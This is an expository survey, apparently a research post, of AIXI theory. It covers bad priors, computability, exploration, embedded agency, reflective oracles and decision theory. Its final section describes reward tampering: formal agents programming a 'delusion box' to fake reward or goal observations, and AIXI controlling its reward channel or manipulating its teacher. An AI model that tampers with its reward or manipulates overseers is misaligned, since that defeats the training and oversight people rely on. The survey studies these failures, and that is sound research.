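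Leike and Hutter apply this to a task that should suit AIXI well, predicting a sequence of bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets only every third bit right. It earns an average of 1/3 per step, well above $\varepsilon$, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows $\pi$ and does worse than random guessing. Either of two changes would prevent this. The first is to give AIXI a horizon of one step, so that it ignores future punishment. The second is to restrict its hypotheses to ergodic Markov decision processes, which rule out permanent punishment, and let its effective horizon grow without limit.

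For any computable policy and any chosen margin, there is a dogmatic prior under which AIXI's expected reward is within that margin of the policy's in every environment. If the agent's lifetime is finite, every policy is uniquely optimal under some universal prior. These proofs establish that such priors exist, but don't show that a universal Turing machine someone would actually choose produces such behaviour. Orseau's theorem has milder consequences but holds for every fixed prior.

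### Indifference, and the collapse of the other guarantees

The indifference prior produces a different failure in an AIXI with two actions and a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program begins with a key of $m$ random bits, one for each step. The machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing the choice to the environment if the bit for that step is 1, and leaves the choice unchanged if it is 0.

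In the lever example with one step to go, left was worth 0.6 and right 0.2. Half the weight is now on worlds where the levers are as labelled and half on worlds where they are swapped, so each lever is worth 0.4. With more steps, learning one bit of the key doesn't help the agent predict the next, so all actions stay tied for the whole lifetime. Every policy is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and someone would have to rebuild it for each lifetime.

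Pareto optimality fails as a criterion for choosing between policies, even without a special prior. With only two possible worlds, always pulling right was not Pareto optimal, because the policy of pulling right only once was never worse and sometimes better. But the class of all computable environments includes a world that pays nothing for the first right pull, then pays 1 forever if the agent pulls right again and 0 forever if it does not. Always pulling right does better in that world, so pulling right only once no longer dominates it. Leike and Hutter show that the same construction works for any policy and any rival, so every policy is Pareto optimal in the full class. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, as the theorem states, but so is an agent that does nothing.

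Balanced Pareto optimality still distinguishes between policies, but the ranking depends on the machine. Leike and Hutter construct a score that gives 99 per cent of its weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to maximum reward. AIXI scores at most 0.01, while a policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Their proof works for any percentage below 100. Suitable weights can also make "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a theory relative to a choice of machine.

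These results don't invalidate the definition of AIXI, and AIXI is still the best agent on average under its own prior. Genewein and colleagues add that this prior isn't arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That seems right about the preference for short programs, but the theory doesn't determine which language to measure the programs in, and Leike and Hutter's examples depend entirely on that choice.

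### Why prediction can tolerate a bad machine

Researchers had some excuse for thinking that the machine would not matter, since for prediction it mostly doesn't. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the usual reason. *Realism about the external world* notes that for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$c\,M_U(x)\;\le\; M_V(x)\;\le\; C\,M_U(x)$$

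Solomonoff induction makes at most a constant multiple of K mistakes when predicting a computable sequence of bits, where K is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the universal Turing machine used to define K increases it by at most the length of an interpreter, so it raises the bound by a limited number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The dogmatic prior is harmless by this standard. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives every history at least a twentieth of the probability that the ordinary mixture gives it. A factor of 20 is a handicap of four or five bits for a predictor, but it can determine whether an agent ever tries the other lever, and nothing that happens later corrects this.

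Even for prediction, the guarantee is limited. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the bound on errors is finite but can be arbitrarily large on any particular sequence, so a predictor with a bad enough reference machine could keep making errors for an impractically long time.

Requiring a "natural" machine does not exclude dogmatism if "natural" means that the machine can exchange programs with a familiar one through short interpreters. Leike and Hutter calculated that running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, which rounds up to 4 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes an interpreter roughly as long as a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, which need not be long if the policy is simple. The test also requires someone to choose the familiar machine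 first. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking machines according to how easily other machines simulate them, but this failed because the ranking process never settles on a stable distribution.

### Exploring on purpose, and what it costs

An agent that explores too little can be made to explore more than its beliefs recommend. Thompson sampling is a simple way to do this. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for about one effective horizon as if that environment were certainly the real one, and then draws again.

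A dogmatic prior can't keep such an agent obedient forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture rather than the punishing world. Eventually the agent draws a world in which disobeying is the best plan, disobeys, and finds out whether the punishment is real. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that in any environment within a countable class, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best available value goes to zero.

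The same work also covers regret, the difference between what the agent has earned and what the best policy would have earned from the start. If the agent can recover from its mistakes, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. Leike's thesis covers both the negative results and this response to them, and calls the guarantee objective because it doesn't depend on the prior.

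Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. Whenever the amount it expects to learn by exploring exceeds a threshold, it stops pursuing reward for a while and acts to learn as much as it can. The threshold falls over time, but so does the amount left to learn, and the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any universal machine. A later agent, Inq, explores at random times and is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting.

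These guarantees are limited because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent caught in a trap where no action earns any reward therefore counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter also noted that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it knows that they are very probably dangerous or would lose it a great deal of reward.

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. They assume that the real environment never lets the agent settle into near-maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, in the sense that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The result is slightly weaker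 for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, for which the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The proof rests on a lemma that such an agent must keep trying every computable course of action. Suppose it tries one exactly $n$ times and then stops. There is a computable world that matches the real one so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after try $n+1$. An agent with a guarantee in all computable worlds therefore has to try again, whatever the value of $n$. If each try carries a 1 per cent chance of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 tries and about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. The lemma applies to Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq even without the No Heaven assumption.

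As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether jumping from high enough up would make it possible to fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, even though flying seemed unlikely, because only jumping could settle the question and the possible loss from never flying was huge.

The theorem gives no timescale, and it assumes that the agent does not rule out any computable world in advance. It might not apply to a system built for a narrower class of worlds. But many proofs in reinforcement-learning theory assume an ergodic environment, so their guarantees do not hold where destruction is possible.

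Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from doing so. If its effective horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the mentor's policy, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. This does not guarantee safe exploration if the mentor is reckless.

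In a forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, someone asks why not simply prefer Bayesian optimality, since AIXI at least stops exploring when it should. The reply is that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so Bayesian optimality alone barely constrains how much an agent will explore or learn. The role of a parent or mentor is to help a Bayesian reasoner explore and learn.

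### Is AIXI's caution a fault?

Cole Wyeth, who wrote the work on general utility functions with Hutter, doesn't think the bad priors are much of an obstacle. On this view, they show only that a universal prior is not a state of perfect ignorance. The choice of machine encodes some knowledge, just as any language makes some ideas quicker to express than others. Wyeth also considers it reasonable for AIXI not to explore when it judges the risk too high. Cohen and colleagues likewise consider AIXI's tendency to stop exploring reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't stop.

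Wyeth also points out that AIXI can correct its misconceptions if someone supplies the missing data. A record of interactions in which somebody pulled the right lever and was rewarded would immediately rule out the punishing world. According to the malign-prior argument, some programs in the prior might be trying to manipulate AIXI's predictions. Wyeth treats this as a more complicated case of a bad prior that prevents exploration.

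This reply seems right that a general agent can't be both safe from every trap and sure to find every opportunity. But it gives up the idea that AIXI is optimal in a sense everyone must accept. AIXI's caution is only as sensible as its prior, and an agent whose dogmatic prior makes it avoid a harmless lever is reasoning just as correctly as one that avoids a cliff. The practical work is therefore choosing the prior and the training data, and the optimality theorems offer little guidance on either.

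### How far AIXI is from computable

Another set of theorems concerns whether a computer could even approximate AIXI. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks degrees of incomputability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) defines the relevant terms. A program can approximate an estimable quantity to any precision requested in advance. It can approximate a lower semicomputable quantity from below, with estimates that never decrease. For a limit-computable quantity, the estimates may move in either direction and converge to the right value, but no one knows at any stage how close they are.

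Whether a given program ever stops is a limit-computable question. A computer can answer "no", run the program, and change its answer to "yes" if the program stops, so it revises the answer at most once. Whether a program keeps printing forever is harder to determine, because the symbols printed so far never show whether more will follow. No computable procedure for revising answers eventually settles on the right one for every program.

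Solomonoff's $M(x)$ is lower semicomputable, but the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such quantities, so successive estimates of it can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this probability is limit-computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) identified two further difficulties with AIXI. One is that actions can tie. The answer-revising algorithm in Hutter's 2000 report would make AIXI limit-computable if it always settled on an action, but when two actions have exactly the same value, its estimates may switch between favouring one and favouring the other for ever. The solution is to accept any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. The algorithm can then keep its current choice until another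 action looks clearly better, and it eventually stops switching.

The other difficulty comes from the infinite horizon. The definition in Hutter's 2005 textbook counts rewards only in histories that never end, so evaluating it involves determining which programs print for ever, which is hard. The definition also leads to strange choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the interaction ends, while another gives 0.01 and the interaction continues for ever without further reward. The textbook AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter replaced this definition with one that counts every reward received, whether or not the interaction later ends.

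| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| finite lifetime | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| infinite horizon, textbook definition | at most two levels above | at most one level above, and on some machines not limit-computable |
| infinite horizon, counting every reward | at most one level above | limit-computable |

Exact AIXI with the textbook's infinite horizon is therefore not limit-computable, at least on some machines. Leike and Hutter's lower bounds don't settle whether the exact agent is limit-computable in the other two versions. This matters little in practice, because the margin $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero as the agent ages without making the approximation any harder to compute in this sense.

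Wyeth and Hutter needed a related condition when they let AIXI maximise a general utility function. The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future affect its value only slightly. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy, not even an uncomputable one.

Leike and Hutter argued that any ideal agent must be limit-computable to be of any use as a guide to practical research. This is a weak requirement, because a limit-computable agent might need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first action well.

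No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine is used. If one were, a program could simulate it and serve as an adversarial environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 forever after the agent first does anything else. AIXI would learn to predict its own reward in this environment correctly, so its expected reward would fall towards 0. The adversarial program starts with some fixed positive weight $w$, and its weight never falls below $w$ because it predicts every percept correctly. The expected reward from deviating is therefore always at least $w$. Once AIXI's expected reward from its own policy fell below $w$, it would have to deviate from what AIXI does, which is a contradiction.

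## Theorems and thought experiments on an agent that is part of its world

Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program, and no program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses generally leave out any world that contains AIXI itself. Any agent that people actually built would be part of its world, running on a computer that others could inspect, overheat, copy or smash. AIXI's formula cannot express any of this, because only actions and percepts cross the boundary between the agent and the world. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes this boundary as a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. This objection led many agent foundations researchers to set AIXI aside.

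*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the best-known statement of the problem. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is separate from the game, affects it only by pressing buttons, and can hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she reasons about and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but an AI system would be in Emmy's position.

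Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four groups:

- **Decision theory.** Alexei can ask what the game would do after each button press. Emmy is a process within the world, so if she understands herself well enough, she may already know what she will do. It is then unclear what it means to ask what would happen if she did something else.
- **World models.** Emmy is smaller than her world, so none of her hypotheses can describe it completely. Theorems which assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses don't apply to her.
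- **Delegation.** Emmy can rewrite herself or build a successor that is smarter than she is, and needs some reason to trust a mind she can't fully predict.
- **Subsystems.** A search process that Emmy starts in order to solve a problem might turn into an optimiser with goals of its own.

Several of these worries began as thought experiments about AIXI, and Cole Wyeth has replied to most of them.

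### Anvils and radiation

In a 2008 blog comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its time-limited version AIXI*tl* would "at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. Fox's *Anvil Problem* traces this to AIXI's formula, which takes a maximum over actions at every future step. The formula therefore assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the best action, whatever has happened in between, and treats a crushed computer as just another object in the environment.

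AIXI can represent death as a program that stops printing percepts, but surviving makes it overconfident. Each new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped by then, so AIXI's estimate of the risk of dying on its present course tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still believe that some untried action would be fatal.

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, arguing that people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly got along fine. But people also feel pain, and those who can't often injure themselves badly. Wyeth suggests that designers could supply a substitute for pain by lowering the reward whenever sensors detect damage. AIXI would learn to avoid this signal long before understanding what it meant.

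Pain sensors don't help when the damage alters the agent's choices. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes Samuel Alexander's example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. Suppose that in a radioactive room each correct action gives a reward of 1 and each mistake gives 0, and that radiation turns half of the robot's actions into mistakes. Working in a clean room always gives 0.6. AIXI correctly learns the rewards for correct actions and mistakes. It then plans to act correctly in the radioactive room, expects a reward of 1, and goes back in, where it averages 0.5. It never corrects this expectation, because it plans its own actions rather than predicting them.

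Wyeth and Hutter's solution changes how AIXI treats its past actions. Ordinary AIXI takes the recorded actions as given, as if someone else had chosen them. The modified agent, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, ignores these records and recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step. In the radioactive room, it finds that it chose correctly every time but was rewarded only half the time, so it moves to the clean room. Wyeth proved that if a computable rule alters the agent's actions, hardened AIXI receives exactly the reward ordinary AIXI would receive in a world with that rule built in.

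To deal with the anvil, engineers would first interfere with the agent's computer in harmless ways. Hardened AIXI would learn that disturbing the computer changes what its body does, and could infer that crushing it would do so permanently. This seems a good answer for the exact agent, provided that someone supplies the demonstration. It is less secure for the approximations that could be built. An approximation that gains computing power will disagree with some of its own earlier choices, and might blame tampering for the difference. It could then conclude that acquiring more computing power prevents tampering. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this happens.

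### An agent whose code others can read

In Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, a robot called Rob runs AIXI*tl* and carries cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100 and will trade if it can verify in advance that Rob will hand over the $1. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it inspects the first eight registers (storage slots) of Rob's computer to check for a short program that drops the cargo and then does nothing else. A few lines of fixed code can win this game, but AIXI*tl* can't win even by accident, however long it practises, because it controls only its output register and the rest of the computer keeps running AIXI*tl*.

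In a second game, Omega measures Rob's temperature instead of reading Rob's code. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with 0 by finding an exploit, which takes a lot of computation. Omega can protect itself by defecting, which gives each of them 1. Heavy computation produces heat, so a cautious Omega defects whenever Rob warms up. Playing as Rob, AIXI*tl* always gets 1, because it runs a vast number of programs before each action and can't suspend them.

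Wyeth replies that no code implements AIXI, so the argument concerns one particular approximation. People would fail such tests too. Most patients could not produce an arbitrary pattern on a brain scan if a doctor made treatment depend on it. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation a mental workspace, so that it chooses some of its computations the way it chooses actions. It could then learn which computations cause heat. Wyeth also thinks situations like the one Soares describes almost never occur.

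The workspace might be enough for the thermometer game, although the part of the agent that chooses what to compute would still produce heat. Soares had considered a similar repair, connecting AIXI*tl*'s output to its own source code. But AIXI's guarantees don't carry over, because an agent that picks its next program may pick one that doesn't model its environment. Software agents will probably face this problem more often than people do, because programs are much easier to copy and inspect than brains. Soares's limited objection that AIXI is not the ideal for agents whose internal workings affect their reward still holds.

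### Existential despair

In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Christiano argues that an approximation of AIXI might go wrong because it understood physics too well. Suppose it has worked out the laws of physics and runs on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire leading in and another leading out. One hypothesis is that its outputs set the signal on the outgoing wire and physics determines the rest. Another is that its outputs do nothing, because physics already determines everything, including that signal.

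Both hypotheses fit all the data, but the physics-only one is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where in the universe the outputs enter. Christiano estimates the difference at about 10,000 bits, which gives the physics-only hypothesis $2^{10{,}000}$ times as much weight.

Under the physics-only hypothesis, nothing the agent does matters, so the hypothesis has no influence on its choice of action. But the sensible hypothesis doesn't determine the choice either, because there are many others of intermediate length. In Christiano's deliberately silly example, the outputs do nothing unless the agent produces a certain string of 19 digits, which earns it a large reward. An agent guided by such hypotheses would try one meaningless string after another.

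Wyeth replies that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so they need no bits to explain them. As long as the agent's body does what the agent chose, the record of choices explains the body's actions perfectly and more simply than any physical explanation. Wyeth also expects the strange hypotheses to cancel out.

This reply looks right for exact AIXI, since a physics-only program would have to compute AIXI's outputs, which no program can do in general. It is weaker for an approximation, because Christiano had already treated the actions as free input, and the 10,000 bits are needed to connect that input to the right wire. Cancellation also has to be extremely precise. If hypotheses that predict reward for some string even slightly outweigh those that predict punishment, the difference can exceed the weight of a hypothesis penalised by 10,000 bits.

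Christiano describes a possible way around this problem. The agent can check at every step that its outputs match the signal on the wire, but it is too slow to simulate its own computer and check that physics predicts the same signal. The sensible hypothesis may therefore gain more evidence. But this depends on the agent's ignorance of its own hardware, and an agent that could watch that hardware might lose the protection. Neither side has a proof about approximations.

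### Self-modification

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will always be AIXI. Soares doesn't consider this a mistake, because an agent with unlimited computation doesn't need to upgrade itself. But an AI system that improved itself would have to acquire computing power and change its own design while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI provides no tools for studying this.

Wyeth agrees, but doesn't think this is the main obstacle to alignment. Nobody knows how to build even a modestly superhuman agent that shares human values, and Wyeth would work on that before working on how such an agent should improve itself. One reader objected that AIs with roughly the ability of human engineers could help build their successors. Self-improvement might then begin before anyone had built the aligned agent. This objection seems strong, and the complaint about self-modification still stands.

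Wyeth's most general defence of AIXI is that rival approaches handle embeddedness no better. Ordinary language-model training does not account for embeddedness at all, yet many people expect it to produce general AI. This is a good reason to doubt that embeddedness prevents anyone from building capable agents. But agent foundations researchers wanted a theory that would predict how such an agent would treat its own hardware, code and successors, and building successful systems without such a theory does not provide one.

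### Reflective oracles

The most radical mathematical response removed the barrier between agent and environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, defined a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment itself computes and can modify. In their most extreme model, an agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Another line of work keeps AIXI's structure but enlarges its set of hypotheses to cover worlds that contain agents like AIXI.

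The obstacle is self-reference. Suppose a program could predict the output of every program. Someone could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself, gets a prediction of 0 or 1, and outputs the opposite, so the prediction is wrong either way.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the paradox by allowing some predictions to be random. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Given a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a threshold $p$, the oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, it may answer at random.

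Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than $1/2$, and the oracle answers yes with probability $q$. The program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so it outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were less than $1/2$, then $1-q$ would be more than $1/2$, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making $q$ equal to 1. If $q$ were more than $1/2$, the oracle would have to answer no every time, making $q$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be $1/2$. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.3$.

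A reflective oracle has to get these odds right for every program at once. Such oracles exist, and at least one is limit-computable.

The contrary program resembles a player in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who predicts it, so both players have to randomise. Fallenstein and colleagues used this similarity to give game theory a new foundation, in which agents treat other players as ordinary parts of the environment rather than as special objects that the rules of the game must list.

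### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the grain of truth problem in 1993. They asked for a set of strategies that always contains a best reply for a player who assumes the opponent is using a strategy from the set but is unsure which one. If the best reply is outside the set, players who all reason this way will each rule out the strategies the others actually use.

Small sets with this property are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, one set with the property contains the strategies "cooperate until step $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever", with one for each $t$ and one that never defects first. Whatever mixture of these the opponent might be using, one of them is a best reply.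 Large sets are much harder to find. The set of all computable strategies, for example, lacks the property because the best reply to a mixture of all of them may not be computable.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. To choose between two actions, a Bayesian player in effect asks the oracle which has the higher expected reward. If they tie, the oracle may answer at random, because both actions are equally good. A program that consults the oracle can therefore compute the player's best reply, so the best reply belongs to the set.

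The 2016 theorem concerns players that use Thompson sampling, because a Bayesian player may stop exploring too soon. For any margin $\varepsilon$, these players converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. The equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and Leike notes that it doesn't imply cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

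The 2016 work was mainly about players who don't know the rules of their game. It did not correctly state or fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the rules. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor filled this gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They proved that ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium without Thompson sampling. This is surprising because Bayesian players don't have to randomise, yet every equilibrium in games like matching pennies involves random play. All the strategies involved are limit-computable.

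An important weakness is that all the players must consult the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and Wyeth points out that none stands out as the correct one. Part of the problem of how independent agents come to have compatible beliefs therefore remains, as the problem of how they come to choose the same oracle.

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose hypotheses have access to a reflective oracle, which lets it consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, and it answers the objection that AIXI is too complex to appear among its own hypotheses, but it still has unlimited computation.

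### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole history, including the agent's own actions. Researchers had generally assumed this fails, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and test it in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the action just taken.

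Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, since one of its hypotheses is that percepts copy actions, which is always right. Joint AIXI's hypotheses must also account for the actions. Wyeth and Hutter show that an adversary can choose a sequence of actions, too irregular for any program to produce, on which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, even though a person would see the pattern almost at once.

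The failure comes from the probability lost to programs that stop printing. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 makes joint AIXI's beliefs converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. The original version therefore keeps assigning substantial probability to there being no next percept, rather than to the wrong percept. For example, if it assigns 0.7 to the copy, 0 to the other percept and 0.3 to the history ending, rescaling raises the probability of the copy to 1.

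Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice, because an agent that chose its own actions might never produce the adversary's sequence.

Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI, which keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. AIXI plans by taking a maximum at every future step. Self-AIXI takes a maximum only for its next action, then averages over what it expects itself to do:

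$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\,\sum_{e_k}\psi(e_k)\sum_{a_{k+1}}\zeta(a_{k+1})\sum_{e_{k+1}}\psi(e_{k+1})\cdots\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big]$$

Here $\psi$ is the agent's probability for each percept and $\zeta$ is its probability for each of its own later actions, both given the history up to that point. The agent no longer has to search through every possible plan, but its choices depend on how it expects to act later.

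The two-lever example shows the effect. AIXI tests the right lever once its horizon reaches 7 steps, because it knows that it will switch levers if the test succeeds. Suppose that Self-AIXI gives only probability $s$ to switching for good after a success, and otherwise expects to go back to the left lever. Testing is then worth

$$0.2+(0.6+0.08\,s)(m-1)$$

compared with $0.6\,m$ for always pulling left. With $s = 1$ this is AIXI's calculation. With $s = 1/2$, testing pays only from a horizon of 12 steps, and with $s = 0$ it never pays.

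In a more striking case from Wyeth, an agent on an island wants to reach another island but would much rather stay put than drown. It swims very well, so the best plan is to jump in and swim. But if it isn't sure it will choose to swim once in the water, it may never jump, and so never find out that it would have swum. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to optimal behaviour, but Wyeth argues that the proof relies on an assumption that practically rules out such cases. The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, which reflective oracles can guarantee.

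Wyeth's own version, self-reflective AIXI, combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and percepts. It can learn that radiation corrupts its actions without the extra machinery of hardened AIXI. Wyeth tried to prove that it acts almost optimally if it is confident enough in its future behaviour, but has since marked the proof as broken. There may be an unavoidable trade-off, because an agent that assumes it will carry out its plans can't foresee interference with them, but one that allows for interference may be too unsure of finishing a plan to start it.

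### Twins, causes and evidence

An agent that predicts its own actions can also treat them as evidence about other agents. Suppose two identical copies of an AI agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. One copy's choice can't affect the other's, so the probability $p$ that the other cooperates is the same either way. Cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p+(1-p)=1+2p$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever $p$ is.

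Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken. If the copies make the same choice with probability $c$, then cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $3(1-c)+c=3-2c$. Cooperating is better whenever $c$ is above $3/4$. For perfect copies ($c=1$), cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The usual objection to evidential decision theory is that an action can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. If a gene caused both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, deciding to smoke would be evidence of having the gene, but deciding not to smoke wouldn't change one's genes. The twin case is harder to dismiss, because the same reasoning process produces both twins' choices.

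AIXI is a causal reasoner. The programs it uses as hypotheses take its actions as input, so choosing an action never changes their relative weights. Joint AIXI's hypotheses also predict its actions and gain or lose weight according to how well they do so, which makes it an evidential reasoner.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues build a full theory on this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider whole universes that include the agent itself. They also show why such an agent would expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both, so a prior that favours short programs gives it more weight. They think this matters in practice because several AI systems may be instances of one base model, and such models already predict actions and percepts together.

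Reflective oracles again make it possible for the agents' hypotheses to include their actual universe. When the hypotheses do include it, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This makes cooperation between twins possible but doesn't guarantee it, since an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes may still be wrong.

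Wyeth thinks causal reasoning is less of a handicap for AIXI than its critics suppose, because anyone who wants to predict an agent's choice will usually have to simulate the agent. A causal reasoner that can't tell whether it is in the simulation has a causal reason to act as it would want the predictor to expect. But this doesn't help the twins, because neither is simulating the other.

### Limited computation and self-improvement

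All of these agents have unlimited computation. A real embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to decide what is worth computing. It may be unsure of the result of a calculation even when it has all the relevant information. AIXI never faces this problem, so it would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad. Wyeth once hoped to extend the theory to limited computation but no longer believes this can be done directly, though studying approximations of AIXI might help.

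Wyeth also thinks critics of AIXI are asking for a great deal, because a complete theory of limited embedded agents would come close to specifying the best possible program for any given computer, which would solve most of the problem of building AI. The alternatives to AIXI are also far from such a theory. One approach assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Its best current proposals outperform every polynomial-time method (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem), but they take exponential time themselves.

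Limited computation also makes self-improvement matter. Reflective AIXI can represent other agents like itself, but it would gain nothing from more computing power, so we can learn little from it about agents that would. Wyeth wants to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and to find the minimum changes that would let them, with the aim of delaying self-improving AI.

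## What formal models predict about reward-maximising agents and how to make them safer

When Hutter asked in 2012 whether AIXI would manipulate its teacher, other researchers had already begun to answer the question. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it. Researchers now call this reward tampering: gaining reward by interfering with the process that issues it instead of doing the intended task. AIXI is useful for studying the problem because its goal and beliefs are fully specified, so researchers can work out when tampering would increase its expected reward.

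### Agents that can edit what they see

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave AIXI-like agents a delusion box, a device between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program that the box applies to every observation before the agent receives it. At first the program changes nothing. The box stands for anything that lets a real agent alter its own inputs, such as access to the hardware that issues its reward.

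Ring and Orseau compared four agents that reason in the same way but value different things. The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. The goal-seeking agent, which scores when its observations show it has reached a goal, programs the box to display those observations. The prediction-seeking agent scores for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from output it programmed itself.

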